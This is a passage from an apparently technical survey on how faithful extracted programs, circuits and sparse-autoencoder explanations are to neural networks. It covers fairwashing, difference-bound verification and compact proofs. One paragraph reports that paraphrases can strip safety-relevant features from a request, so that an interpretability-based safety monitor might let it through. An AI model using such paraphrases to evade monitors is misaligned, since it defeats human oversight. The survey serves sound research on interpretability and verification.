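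One study simplified an attention layer by compressing its queries and keys to a few dimensions, chosen using 1,000 training strings. With four dimensions, the simplified network made the same prediction as the original almost 100% of the time when the pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect but the simplified version often gave different answers, so anyone who studied only the simplified version would underestimate how well the network handles new patterns.

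Another simplification, which forced each position to attend only to the highest-scoring earlier position, made the opposite error. It matched the original network well except on strings nested more than 10 deep, where the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified version slightly more often. Relying on the simplified version would therefore have hidden some of the network's mistakes.

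Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in larger transformers that predicted the next character of Java code. They simplified one attention head that seemed to be an induction head, then compared the simplified and original networks on characters that the original predicted correctly and that were in words that had already appeared in the code. The two networks agreed on 75% of these characters in Java, but on as few as 61% in programming languages the original had not been trained on. More deeply nested Java code produced no clear gap.

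More recent work finds the same problem with other kinds of explanation. Some researchers describe a network's hidden activations as combinations of features from a learned dictionary. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that such descriptions generally become less faithful on unfamiliar inputs.

A circuit can closely match the network on the inputs used to find it and still fail on similar ones. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, studied circuits in three language models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. In one task, the prompt lists the item in each of several boxes, then names one box, and the model has to say which item is in it. They scored each circuit by how strongly it preferred the right answer, on a scale where the full model scores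 1 and a model with every component disabled scores 0. In one model, a circuit found on prompts that asked about the first item scored 0.93 on such prompts but 0.27 on prompts that asked about the eighth.

Rai and colleagues made 136 comparisons of this kind between two versions of one task. In 43, each circuit also worked on the other version. In 86, only one circuit did, and in 7, neither did.

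### Testing the steps by intervention

Comparing outputs cannot show whether a program follows the network's steps. Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. One program adds a and b first, then c, while another adds b and c first, then a. The two programs always give the same output, so no test input can show which one better matches the network's steps.

An intervention can show whether a network that adds a, b and c stores a + b or b + c along the way. A researcher picks out the units that seem to store a + b, runs the network on 4, 5 and 9, and copies the values of those units into a run on 1, 2 and 3. If the units store a + b, the network should add 9 and 3 and output 12. If they store b + c, it should add 1 and 14 and output 15.

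This is an interchange intervention. To score a program with it, researchers make the same swap in the program and in the network, and measure how well the two outputs match (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*). A perfect score over all possible swaps would be strong evidence that the program's variables correspond to something in the network. In practice researchers try only a sample of swaps, so the limits of sampling apply too.

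To test a circuit, researchers instead replace the signals from everything outside it with values from another prompt, average values or zeros, then check whether the model still behaves the same way. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, found that the worse of two circuits can score higher on such a test. They compared circuits of equal size, scoring each by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's. Then they checked on new prompts how often each circuit reproduced the model's behavior. Among circuits found by four automatic methods, the one that reproduced the behavior less often had the higher score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

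The choice of replacement values made a large difference. For one task, completing a range of years with a later year, Geng and colleagues made circuits by editing a known one. The score ranked the worse circuit higher in 4.4% of pairs when the replacement values came from other prompts, and in 53.4%, about the same as chance, when they were zeros.

Geng and colleagues think the replacements cause the problem by feeding the remaining components inputs they would never receive in a normal run. When they restored some of the normal signals for 100 pairs with persistent wrong rankings, 96 were corrected. However, their measure of which circuit is better also relies on an intervention, since it replaces outside signals with values from other prompts. The measure also counts answers, while the score compares probabilities, so the two would sometimes disagree even if the replacements did no harm.

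Researchers also dispute what a successful swap proves. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues warned that a swap can activate a pathway that is dormant in normal use and so make a wrong explanation look right, which they called an "interpretability illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues answered that this definition of an illusion also rules out explanations most people would consider good. They attributed the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their explanations.

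A high score also doesn't show that a circuit represents a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit using a mix of addition problems and box prompts. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as well as the circuits found separately for each task. But the addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. The joint circuit seems to mostly combine two mechanisms, since 98% of its connections appeared in at least one of the separate circuits.

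### Several programs for one network

Even perfect scores on these tests may not single out one program. Méloux and colleagues showed this with XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A program can compute XOR in several ways. For example, it can check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or check whether only the first is 1 or only the second is 1.

They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each, small enough to examine exhaustively. First they looked for parts of the network that compute XOR on their own, and found 85. For each part, they then listed every way of labeling its units as logic gates that was consistent with the units' values, an average of 536 per part and about 45,500 in total. They also started with two candidate programs and looked for places in the network that could store each program's variables. Both programs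 achieved perfect interchange scores, with 159 such placements between them.

Larger networks allowed more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of labeled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. None of the networks had exactly one labeled circuit.

These are extreme cases, because two binary inputs have only four combinations to test. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic functions at once, the number of explanations fell. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. Preferring the simplest explanation still left several to choose from.

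Whether it matters that the explanations conflict depends on their purpose. Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation can be useful without being the only valid one, as long as it predicts the network's behavior or helps to control it. Any program equivalent to the network can be used to prove a property of the outputs. But repairing the network by editing a particular unit requires knowing what that unit does, and the explanations conflict on that point.

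Internal values can distinguish some programs that outputs cannot. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* describes six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of them sort the list and two count. The experiment used 100 transformers for each program, all at least 96% accurate, and scored how hard it was to tell two groups of networks apart by their internal values, from 0 (always distinguishable) to 1 (indistinguishable). Sorting programs averaged 0.43 when compared with one another and 0.01 when compared with counting programs. However, each transformer was constrained to follow a known program, so the experiment doesn't show how to choose among several programs that all fit one ordinary network.

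### Copying the network or solving the task

A higher fidelity score is not always an improvement. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, pointed out that when a network gives a wrong answer, its extracted program can match either the network or the correct answer, but not both. Zhou called this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. An earlier algorithm that Zhou helped develop could produce rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy, or the reverse, depending on its settings.

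Zhou proposed choosing one measure according to the rules' purpose: accuracy if they will replace the network, and fidelity if they are meant to explain it.

Fidelity alone therefore doesn't show how accurate a program is. Suppose a two-class classification network is 90% accurate, and a program has 95% fidelity to it. The program is 85% accurate if all their disagreements fall on inputs the network gets right, and 95% accurate if they all fall on inputs the network gets wrong.

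Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, shows that an extracted formula can lose the accuracy that made the network worth using. Eshbaugh measures both fidelity and accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. A network that predicted medical insurance costs had an accuracy of 0.87, compared with 0.78 for a linear formula fitted directly to the data. A linear formula fitted to the network's predictions instead had a fidelity of 0.92 but an accuracy of only 0.67, lower than that of the formula fitted directly to the data.

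In another test, Eshbaugh trained a network to predict house prices, using only data from the middle 80% of the income range. A linear model that imitated the network had a fidelity of about 0.65 both in that range and in the top 10% of incomes. It predicted prices much less accurately than the network in the middle range but more accurately in the top 10%. Fidelity stayed about the same even though the network was less reliable in the top 10%.

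The choice is even harder for control policies. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?* (Bewley, 2020) points out that researchers can measure fidelity in the states the network visits, the states the program visits, or a selection of important states, and that each can give a different result. It cites an experiment in which decision trees imitated car-driving policies. The largest trees were over 99.9% accurate on new test data, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes.

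### Hiding discrimination behind high fidelity

Mismatches can also be deliberate. Suppose a model approves loans for 300 of 1,000 men and 170 of 1,000 women, a gap of 13 percentage points. A company could publish a rule list that copies every decision except that it approves 72 of the women the model refused. The list's fidelity is 96.4%, but its gap is only 5.8 points.

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, wrote a program that searches for such lists. It scores each candidate by

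(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

Disagreement is the share of cases in which the list and the model differ, and unfairness is the gap between the two groups. Raising β makes the search favor lists that look fairer, while λ keeps the list short. Aïvodji and colleagues used the program to explain a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, that predicted whether people had high incomes. The forest had a gap of 13 points between men and women. The best list agreed with the forest on 90.8% of cases and had a gap of 5.8 points. Being male was the second most important feature in the forest's decisions but the least important in the list's.

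A follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), extended the tests to deep neural networks and other measures of fairness. On four datasets, simple formulas at least halved the apparent unfairness while keeping fidelity above 81%, 90%, 92% and 96%. The formulas worked about as well for people outside the group they were designed to persuade, so testing them on new cases would not reveal the deception.

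Aïvodji and colleagues suggest examining all the high-fidelity explanations and reporting the range of unfairness among them. If the range is wide, the published explanation is weak evidence of whether the model is fair. An auditor who can run the model can more simply measure the unfairness of its decisions directly.

### Should an explained network be used at all?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against relying on extracted explanations for decisions such as bail or medical treatment. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and the reader usually can't tell when. If it always agrees, the original model is unnecessary. Rudin recommends training a readable model from the start.

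Rudin adds that an explanation can predict a model's outputs well but give the wrong reasons for them. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on it too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may rely only on factors such as age and criminal history that correlate with race. An unfaithful explanation can therefore make a model look worse than it is, not only better.

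Rudin assumes that a perfectly faithful explanation would make the original model interpretable. One reply is that an exact explanation may still be unreadable. The exact list that Lal and Mithal extracted from their income network is far too long for a person to read, though a computer could still check it. Shortening the list brings back Rudin's problem because the list is no longer exact, although on most datasets their shortened lists still had higher fidelity than TREPAN's trees.

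A partial explanation can also be correct. Thrun's rules for the robot arm covered only some of its positions, but every rule was true of the network. Wurm studies rules of the form "if an input meets one condition, the network's output meets another." Such a rule covers only the inputs that meet its condition, so it can be incomplete without misleading anyone, but it is difficult to prove.

Bewley suggests a different use for extracted programs, as a "scientific instrument" for finding a network's flaws, with any uncertainty stated openly. Weiss and colleagues used automata this way to find invalid email addresses that a network accepted. The program can be imperfect because one can check each suspected flaw by running the network.

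Rudin's alternative also requires a good readable model. The evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful features, where simple models often do as well as complex ones. For instance, three rules about age and past crimes predict new arrests as accurately as COMPAS. Rudin had not come across a high-stakes task that required a black box, but nobody has written a readable program that does what a large language model does. The objection is therefore most convincing when a company gives someone an approximate rule as the reason for a decision about them, especially if a simple model would have done as well.

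### What to ask for beside a fidelity figure

A single percentage leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge it. The following would help:

- **The number of tests and where the inputs came from.** They should be inputs that nobody used to build or choose the program. For a control policy, the report should also say whether the network or the program was in control when the states were recorded.
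- **The score of a trivial program.** If a network answers "no" to 95% of inputs, a program that always answers "no" has 95% fidelity.
- **Fidelity on the network's mistakes.** Towell and Shavlik's promoter rules, for example, nearly always matched their networks on training examples but seldom did on the networks' errors.
- **Results on other kinds of input.** These could be longer inputs, inputs from another source, or inputs found by a deliberate search for disagreements. Somani's solver refuted a program that had matched a circuit on every example in the dataset.
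- **The disagreements themselves.** A list of them can show whether they are harmless or concentrated in emergencies or in one group of people.
- **The details of any intervention.** For claims about the network's steps, readers need to know which values the researchers replaced, what they replaced them with, and whether another choice changes the result. They also need to know whether the network has a bypass, another route to the same answer.
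- **Other programs that pass the same tests.** If one of them violates the specification and another satisfies it, the tests have not settled whether the network satisfies it.

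## Does a proof about the extracted program hold for the original network?

A proof about an extracted program carries over to the network only if there is a known bound on how much their outputs can differ anywhere in the domain. If the specification caps a single output, the program's output must stay below the cap by at least that bound. If the specification concerns a choice between actions, the program must score the chosen action above the others by more than twice the bound.

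### The margin a proof needs

Suppose a car's controller scores three actions, "brake," "coast" and "accelerate," and takes the one with the highest score. The domain consists of situations with an obstacle ahead, where braking and coasting are safe and accelerating is not. Write fₐ(x) for the network's score for action a on input x, and gₐ(x) for the program's. Suppose that for every action and every input in the domain,

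|fₐ(x) − gₐ(x)| ≤ d

Suppose also that, on every input, the program scores some safe action s more than 2d above every unsafe action u. The network's score for s is at least gₛ(x) − d, and its score for u is at most gᵤ(x) + d. So

fₛ(x) − fᵤ(x) ≥ gₛ(x) − gᵤ(x) − 2d > 0

The network scores s above every unsafe action, so its highest-scoring action must be safe.

For example, the program might score braking at 5.0, coasting at 4.9 and accelerating at 4.2, so that braking leads accelerating by 0.8. If d is 0.3, the network scores braking at 4.7 or more and accelerating at 4.5 or less. It might coast instead of braking, since its score for coasting could be as high as 5.2, but it will not accelerate. If d is 0.5, the network could score braking at 4.5, coasting at 4.4 and accelerating at 4.7. It would then accelerate, and the proof would not hold for the network.

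Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this argument in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* to verify a pruned copy of a network instead of the original, because the special hardware they design for can hold only small problems. The argument can also prove a network unsafe. If the program prefers an unsafe action by more than 2d on some input, the network chooses an unsafe action there too. With d at 0.3, a lead above 0.6 proves the network safe on that input, a lead below −0.6 proves it unsafe, and a lead in between proves neither.

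Requiring a lead of 2d can be too strict. A network that adds 0.3 to all the program's scores makes the same choices, so it can be better to bound the difference between the program's lead and the network's instead. A verifier can also divide the domain and use a separate d for each part, so a loose bound is enough wherever the program's lead is large.

This argument works badly for decision trees. A ReLU network's scores change continuously, while a tree's output jumps at the edge of each leaf's box. Suppose the tree gives its chosen action a score of 1 and all others 0. Where it switches from braking to coasting, its score for braking drops from 1 to 0, and a continuous score can't stay less than 0.5 away from both values. So d is at least 0.5, and the argument requires a lead of more than 1, but the tree's lead is always 1. Near such boundaries, a verifier has to examine the network itself.

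### Why an average cannot replace the bound

Suppose the program's and the network's scores are identical on 99.5% of inputs and differ by 2 on the rest, so the average difference is 0.01. Using this average as d would require a lead of only 0.02, which the program's lead of 0.8 easily exceeds. But on the remaining 0.5% of inputs, the network could score braking at 3.0 and accelerating at 6.2.

A possible compromise is a bound that holds on a stated share of the domain, measured by volume. Li, Song and Li (2026) propose this for compressed networks in *SimCert*. They argue that a useful network can fail a strict bound because of one rare input, and that such a bound doesn't show whether a network deviates on 0.5% of inputs or 10%. If the scores differ by at most 0.3 on 99% of the domain, and the program's lead always exceeds 0.6, the network is safe on at least 99% of the domain. However,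 the other 1% may contain the emergencies, and a controller may meet those situations more often than their volume suggests.

Their statistical method can also give a much weaker guarantee than the bounds support. In their one-input example, a standard inequality guarantees that two networks match closely on at least 13.9% of inputs, and their own inequality raises this to 23.6%. Calculating the share directly from the same bounds gives at least 78%.

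### Bounding the difference between two networks

One way to find d is to build a large network that feeds the same input to both systems and subtracts their outputs, then use a verifier to find the largest possible result. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) shows why ordinary verifiers do this badly. Suppose one network computes 2.1x and the other 2x, with x between −1 and 1. The outputs differ by 0.1x, so they never differ by more than 0.1. But a verifier that first finds each output's range separately gets −2.1 to 2.1 and −2 to 2, and subtracting these ranges gives −4.1 to 4.1. This is 41 times as wide as the true range, because it allows x to be 1 in one network and −1 in the other.

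Keeping x as a symbol solves the problem for linear formulas, but ReLUs bring it back. ReluDiff therefore pairs each unit in one network with its counterpart in the other and tracks the difference between them, layer by layer. If the paired values entering a layer are x and y, and the layer's weights are W₁ and W₂, then

W₁x − W₂y = W₁(x − y) + (W₁ − W₂)y

The first term is the difference from earlier layers, multiplied by the weights. The second is the difference this layer adds, which is small if the weights are similar. In the example, x and y start out equal, so only the second term remains, and it is at most 0.1 in size. A ReLU cannot enlarge a difference, so the limit of 0.1 still holds after the ReLU is applied. Subtracting the ranges of the two ReLU outputs would give a wider range, −2 to 2.1.

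When the bound is still too loose, ReluDiff splits the input region and tries again. Paulsen and Wang's group first tested it on a network and an exact copy, and it proved in under a second that their outputs never differ by more than a tiny amount. Of two leading verifiers at the time, one timed out after several hours and the other could not prove this however long it ran. Of 842 properties of networks for tasks such as collision avoidance and digit recognition, ReluDiff proved 745, while no other tool proved more than 413.

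*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) tracks the difference between two networks with zonotopes, which give tighter bounds. The paper's tool, VeryDiff, had a median speedup of more than tenfold in eight of nine comparisons when proving that two networks' outputs stay within a fixed distance. To the researchers' surprise, the same technique did not help to prove that two networks always choose the same class. The margin argument explains this. Some inputs lie close to the boundary between two classes, where the lead is almost zero and even a tiny difference could change the choice. Proving that two networks agree across a large domain is usually hopeless, because pruning a network almost always changes some of its choices.

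Teuber and colleagues therefore require agreement only where the original network is confident. If softmax gives the top class a probability of at least p, its score leads every other score by at least

ln(p / (1 − p))

When the network is at least 90% confident, its top score leads every other score by at least 2.2, so a difference of up to 1 in each score cannot change the class. On pruned networks that classify particle jets at CERN, VeryDiff was typically more than 300 times as fast as α,β-CROWN at checking equivalence. This kind of guarantee covers only inputs on which the network is confident.

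These tools still handle only small networks. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* extends VeryDiff to a related problem, where one network receives two slightly different inputs. The extended tool verified networks with up to 561 inputs and either a layer of 500 ReLUs or six layers of 50. The previous best method handled up to 15 ReLUs.

A more serious limitation for program extraction is that the speed comes from the two networks being similar. ReluDiff needs both to have the same structure. Li, Song and Li relax this for pruned networks by putting a zero wherever a unit is missing, so the remaining units still line up. A list of rules or a Python function usually has no units that correspond to the network's, so the verifier has to treat the comparison as an ordinary verification problem on one large network. The aircraft-taxiing benchmark is such a problem,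 but it is easier because it has only four inputs.

Reusing parts of an old proof can save some of the work. A solver's proof often consists of combinations of ReLU states that the solver has shown to be impossible. *MUC-G4* (2025) takes such combinations from a proof about the original network and checks whether they are also impossible in a compressed version. Many still were when compression had only rounded the weights. Pruning changed the units' behavior more, so the remaining search required more computation.

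Any value of d is only as reliable as the tool that produced it. Komendantskaya (2025) warns in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* that bugs and rounding errors can lead even supposedly exact verifiers to wrong conclusions. One remedy is for the verifier to output evidence that a much simpler program can check. Researchers have built such a checker for the verifier Marabou and proved the checker correct.

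Komendantskaya also splits a proof about a whole system into three parts. The first shows that the network has some property. The second shows that the property keeps its intended meaning when the system converts sensor readings into network inputs and network outputs into commands. The third shows that any controller with the property keeps the whole system safe. A proof that carries over from an extracted program supplies only the first part.

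### Layers of a language model and their replacements

Ladner and Althoff apply difference bounds to two kinds of readable network that researchers substitute for parts of a language model. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the residual stream from a few active features, chosen from a dictionary of many thousands. A transcoder uses such features to approximate a feedforward layer. Researchers label each feature based on the texts that activate it, then treat the labels as an explanation of what the model is doing.

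They first tested whether the same features stay the most active after a sentence is paraphrased. The mildest change replaced one word with a synonym, a stronger one replaced all the content words before a chosen word, and the strongest had a language model rephrase the sentence. The table shows the overlap between the top 20 features before and after, averaged over layers. Overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so two lists that share 10 features score 10/30, or 0.33.

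| Model | Replacement | One synonym | Many synonyms | Rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

In one example, the sentence was a question about how to "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment. Four of the top eight features were about biology, and the attack removed all four. A safety monitor that relied on the labels might then allow the request.

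These results are somewhat pessimistic about real paraphrases. For each sentence, Ladner and Althoff recorded the model's internal values on the paraphrases, drew a box around them, and searched the box for the point with the least overlap, which may not correspond to any actual sentence. Some change in the features may also be appropriate, since the language model predicted a different next word for 21% of the mildest paraphrases.

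They then bounded how much each replacement can differ, anywhere in the box, from the part of the model it replaces. An attack found a lower limit on the largest difference by searching for a bad case, and a verifier proved an upper limit. For the autoencoder in layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B, the typical lower and upper limits were 0.055 and 0.225 for one-synonym changes, and 0.187 and 1.935 for rephrased sentences. This autoencoder has 131,072 features, far more than the number of units in the networks VeryDiff compares, but they form a single layer, so there are fewer chances for the bounds to loosen.

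In all five model families, the gap grew in later layers. The differences found by attack also grew, so a weak verifier does not fully explain the widening gap.

Ladner and Althoff retrained a GPT-2 autoencoder from layer 6 with a penalty on the size of its possible error across the whole box, which lowered the proved bound by about 90%. The retrained autoencoder used an average of 14 features per input instead of 74, but it rebuilt ordinary sentences slightly less accurately.

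Even so, the bound remained large, with a median between 48 and 60 across the training settings they tested. The paraphrases, by comparison, typically moved the numbers in the residual stream by only about 0.7 in either direction. A program that compared two of these numbers would need a gap of about 100 between them for its choice to carry over. Of the 20 most active features, only two or three provably stayed in the top 20 throughout the box. An auditor could therefore rely on only a few of the labels, even for one sentence and its paraphrases.

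The guarantees also cover only one layer at a time. Each box comes from recorded paraphrases, and nobody has proved that the previous layer's output always stays inside it. To link the layers, each block's possible outputs would have to fit inside the next block's box, but at layer 6 of GPT-2 the boxes were about five times too small.

### How errors grow from block to block

Even if every layer had a proved bound, the errors could grow on their way through the model. Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, gives a theorem for this. A transformer is a chain of blocks, each consisting of an attention layer and a feedforward layer. Suppose the extracted version of block i differs from the original by at most εᵢ on any input, and that neither version can enlarge the difference between two inputs by more than a factor of Lᵢ. When the extracted model reaches block i, it already carries some error from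 earlier blocks, so

error after block i ≤ Lᵢ × (error before it) + εᵢ

Applying this to each block in turn gives a limit for the whole model. Each block's error is multiplied by the factors of all the blocks after it, and the results are added up. Suppose there are 12 blocks, as in GPT-2, and each is off by 0.01. If every block doubles the error it receives, the error is at most 0.01 after one block, 0.03 after two, 0.07 after three and 40.95 after all 12. The total depends heavily on the factor:

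| Largest growth per block | Limit on total error |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.12 |
| 1.1 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 41 |
| 10 | 1.1 billion |

Andric proved the theorem in the proof checker Lean, but the error limits the theorem gives for real models are too large to be useful. For five blocks of TinyLlama, a language model with 22 blocks, the calculated growth factors ranged from about 160,000 to 600,000. Even if every block had the smallest of these factors, the limit on the total error would exceed 10^100, while the largest difference Andric observed was 2.13.

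Actual growth seems to be much slower. In another experiment, Andric weakened the feedforward layer in block 15, which changed that block's output by at most 4.26. By the end of the model, the largest change was 42.23, about tenfold growth over six blocks, or a factor of roughly 1.5 per block. But Andric measured these changes on only a few prompts, and a proof needs a factor that holds throughout the domain.

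BlockCert's extracted blocks are also no easier to understand than the originals, because they have the same structure and copy the original weights directly. Andric attributes the remaining errors to numerical differences between two implementations of the same calculation. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic can therefore miss differences that appear when the network runs on a computer, so d has to allow for them.

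The software issues a certificate for each block with its measured errors and a digital fingerprint of the files, so anyone can repeat the measurements. The certificates cover only recorded prompts. For TinyLlama, the larger set had 10 prompts totaling 251 tokens. A block can pass even if it closely reproduces the original's output on only 94% of tokens. Andric describes the certificates as empirical evidence, not formal proof. The theorem requires an error limit that holds for every possible input, which the certificates don't provide.

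### What carries over without a bound

Without a bound on how much the program and the network differ, a proof about the program establishes nothing about the network, even if fidelity is high. A counterexample to the program is still useful because the network can be run on it, as in the property-directed checks of recurrent networks. If the network fails too, the violation is real, even if the extraction is poor. If the network passes, as it did on the input that the toy Pong tree failed on, the input can help to correct the program.

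For a control policy, the check has to cover the network's whole run from the same starting point as the program, not just its first action. The network may steer the system into states the program did not reach.

When a verifier finds no counterexample in the program, there is nothing to run on the network as a check, and the network may still be faulty. Some transformers, for example, failed at parity even when the automaton extracted from them was perfect.

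## Can an understanding of the network shorten a proof about the network itself?

An extracted program can help with verification even if nobody can bound how far it differs from the network, because it can suggest how to organize a proof about the network's real weights, as the two-of-three rule did for the threshold unit. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on small transformers, trying to prove statements such as "this network answers at least 95% of all possible inputs correctly."

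The simplest proof runs the network on every input and counts the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy but takes the longest. At the other extreme, proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no work. Gross and colleagues looked for proofs in between. Each consists of a calculation that produces a number from the weights, and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. A wrong explanation of the network can therefore only lower the number.

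The proof must hold for the worst-case values of every signal the explanation leaves out, whereas a test of a circuit would replace those signals with averages or zeros.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each from different random starting weights, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64^4 possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. Each transformer had a single attention head and no feedforward layers, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

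The weights showed that the networks use a simple algorithm:

1. **Attend to larger numbers.** Raising a number by 1 adds about 1.24 to its attention score, which multiplies its weight by about 3.4.
2. **Copy what the head attends to.** Attending to a number raises that number's own output score more than any other. This holds for all numbers above about 6.

For the input 12, 40, 38, 39, the attention weights are roughly 0%, 73%, 6% and 21%, so the network outputs 40.

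The weights also have some smaller effects. The order of the numbers changes the scores slightly, and the last number influences the output without going through the attention head. An explanation can omit these effects, but a proof has to bound them.

### Fewer cases and weaker guarantees

Running the network on all 16.8 million inputs takes about 2^47 operations, or 140 trillion. A much shorter proof uses the fact that the head adds up a separate contribution from each position.

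Suppose the largest number is 40, the last is 12, and the other two are 25 and 33. Take the lead of 40 over some wrong answer and multiply it by the sum that softmax divides by. The result has the same sign as the lead, but it is now a plain sum with one term per position. Call it L(25, 33). If the order of the numbers makes no difference, then

L(25, 33) = ½ L(25, 25) + ½ L(33, 33)

So if 40 leads when the other two numbers are both 25 and when they are both 33, it must also lead when they are 25 and 33. Gross and colleagues use a version of this argument that assumes the worst-case order. The proof only needs to cover inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are about 87,000 ways to choose these, each with a few variants.

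This proof takes about 2^25 operations, four million times fewer than running the network on every input, and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%. The guarantee is below the true accuracy because the proof can't count an input as correct if any of its simplified versions fails, even if the network gets the input itself right.

Even shorter proofs consider only two numbers at a time, but they rely on more of the explanation. For example, numbers far below the largest get almost no attention, so the proof can treat them all as the most harmful one. The last number's direct effect is small, so the proof can use its worst value throughout. The table shows averages over the 151 networks.

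| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Check three numbers at a time | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Check two numbers at a time | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Same, with simplified attention scores | 2^22 | 67.5% |
| Two at a time, without the averaging trick | 2^21 | 34.9% |

The averaging trick avoids combining worst cases that can't occur together. Suppose a proof needs the smallest possible sum of two quantities. In one case, the first is 0 and the second is between 9 and 11. In another, the first is 10 and the second is between −1 and 1. The sum is always at least 9, but adding the two separate minimums gives 0 − 1 = −1. The trick subtracts the second quantity's average in each case and adds it to the first, which makes the first 10 in both cases. What remains of the second is at least −1, so the proof gets a lower bound of 9.

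For a task this small, even 2^25 operations take a computer very little time, so there is no practical reason to accept 70% instead of 95%. The difference in computation would matter with a larger vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion combinations of three tokens but only 2.5 billion pairs.

The guarantees also depend on how well the explanation fits the network. Some proofs assume that attention scores depend only on the size of the number attended to. When proofs of this kind were the same length, they gave better guarantees for networks that fit the assumption more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a general test of how accurate and simple an explanation is.

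### Why small errors ruin a proof

In these networks, the table of attention scores is the product of four matrices. One simple pattern approximates this table with only a small error. A shorter proof could approximate each matrix separately instead of multiplying them. Each approximation is good, but the error bound has to cover the worst possible way the errors could combine. The bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

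If 1,000 errors of size 0.01 all push in the same direction, they add up to 10, but if their directions are random and independent, the total is typically about 0.3. Proving the smaller figure requires showing that these particular errors mostly cancel, and there may be no shorter way to do that than adding them up.

Gross and colleagues suspect that this is common in neural networks. It would help explain why the error limits from Andric's theorem were so much larger than the observed errors.

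### Addition as an area under a curve

Unlike most transformers, the networks that find the largest number have no feedforward layers. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied a feedforward layer in transformers that add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. For 40 and 30, the answer is 11.

Earlier researchers had found that these networks place the numbers around several circles, like hours on a clock, with a different spacing on each. To add two numbers, the network averages their two points on each circle. The angle of the average is halfway between theirs, so the feedforward layer has to double it to get the angle of the sum. Researchers had confirmed that the layer does this, but only by running the network on all 3,481 inputs.

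Yip and colleagues found out how the layer doubles the angle. Each unit has its own angle φ for reading the input and uses twice that angle for its output. The angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up the units is like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles. If s is the sum of the two numbers' angles and t is the angle of a possible answer, the exact area is

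∫ ReLU(cos(s/2 + φ)) × cos(t + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(s − t)

where φ runs once around the circle. The result is largest when t equals s, which is the correct answer.

This explanation gives a single bound that covers every input. After setting aside a linear part that is easy to calculate, Yip and colleagues showed that the slope of the curve is never more than 2. The bound on each rectangle's error therefore depends only on the rectangle's width and position, not on the numbers being added. In their main network, the proved bound was 48% to 70% of the average size of the area, depending on the spacing, while the real error was 3% to 5%. The bound is loose partly because they had no efficient way to show that too much area in one place offsets too little nearby.

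The bound is good evidence that the layer works this way, but it covers only one step and does not prove that the network adds correctly. The explanation also had to be extended to cover pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the circle, whose average is close to the center and has almost no direction. The units compensate with a weaker signal at twice the main frequency.

### Proofs that expose a wrong explanation

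In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used compact proofs to compare explanations. Each of their networks takes a pair of permutations of five objects and has to give the result of applying one after the other. There are 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Two earlier groups of researchers had explained such networks in different ways.

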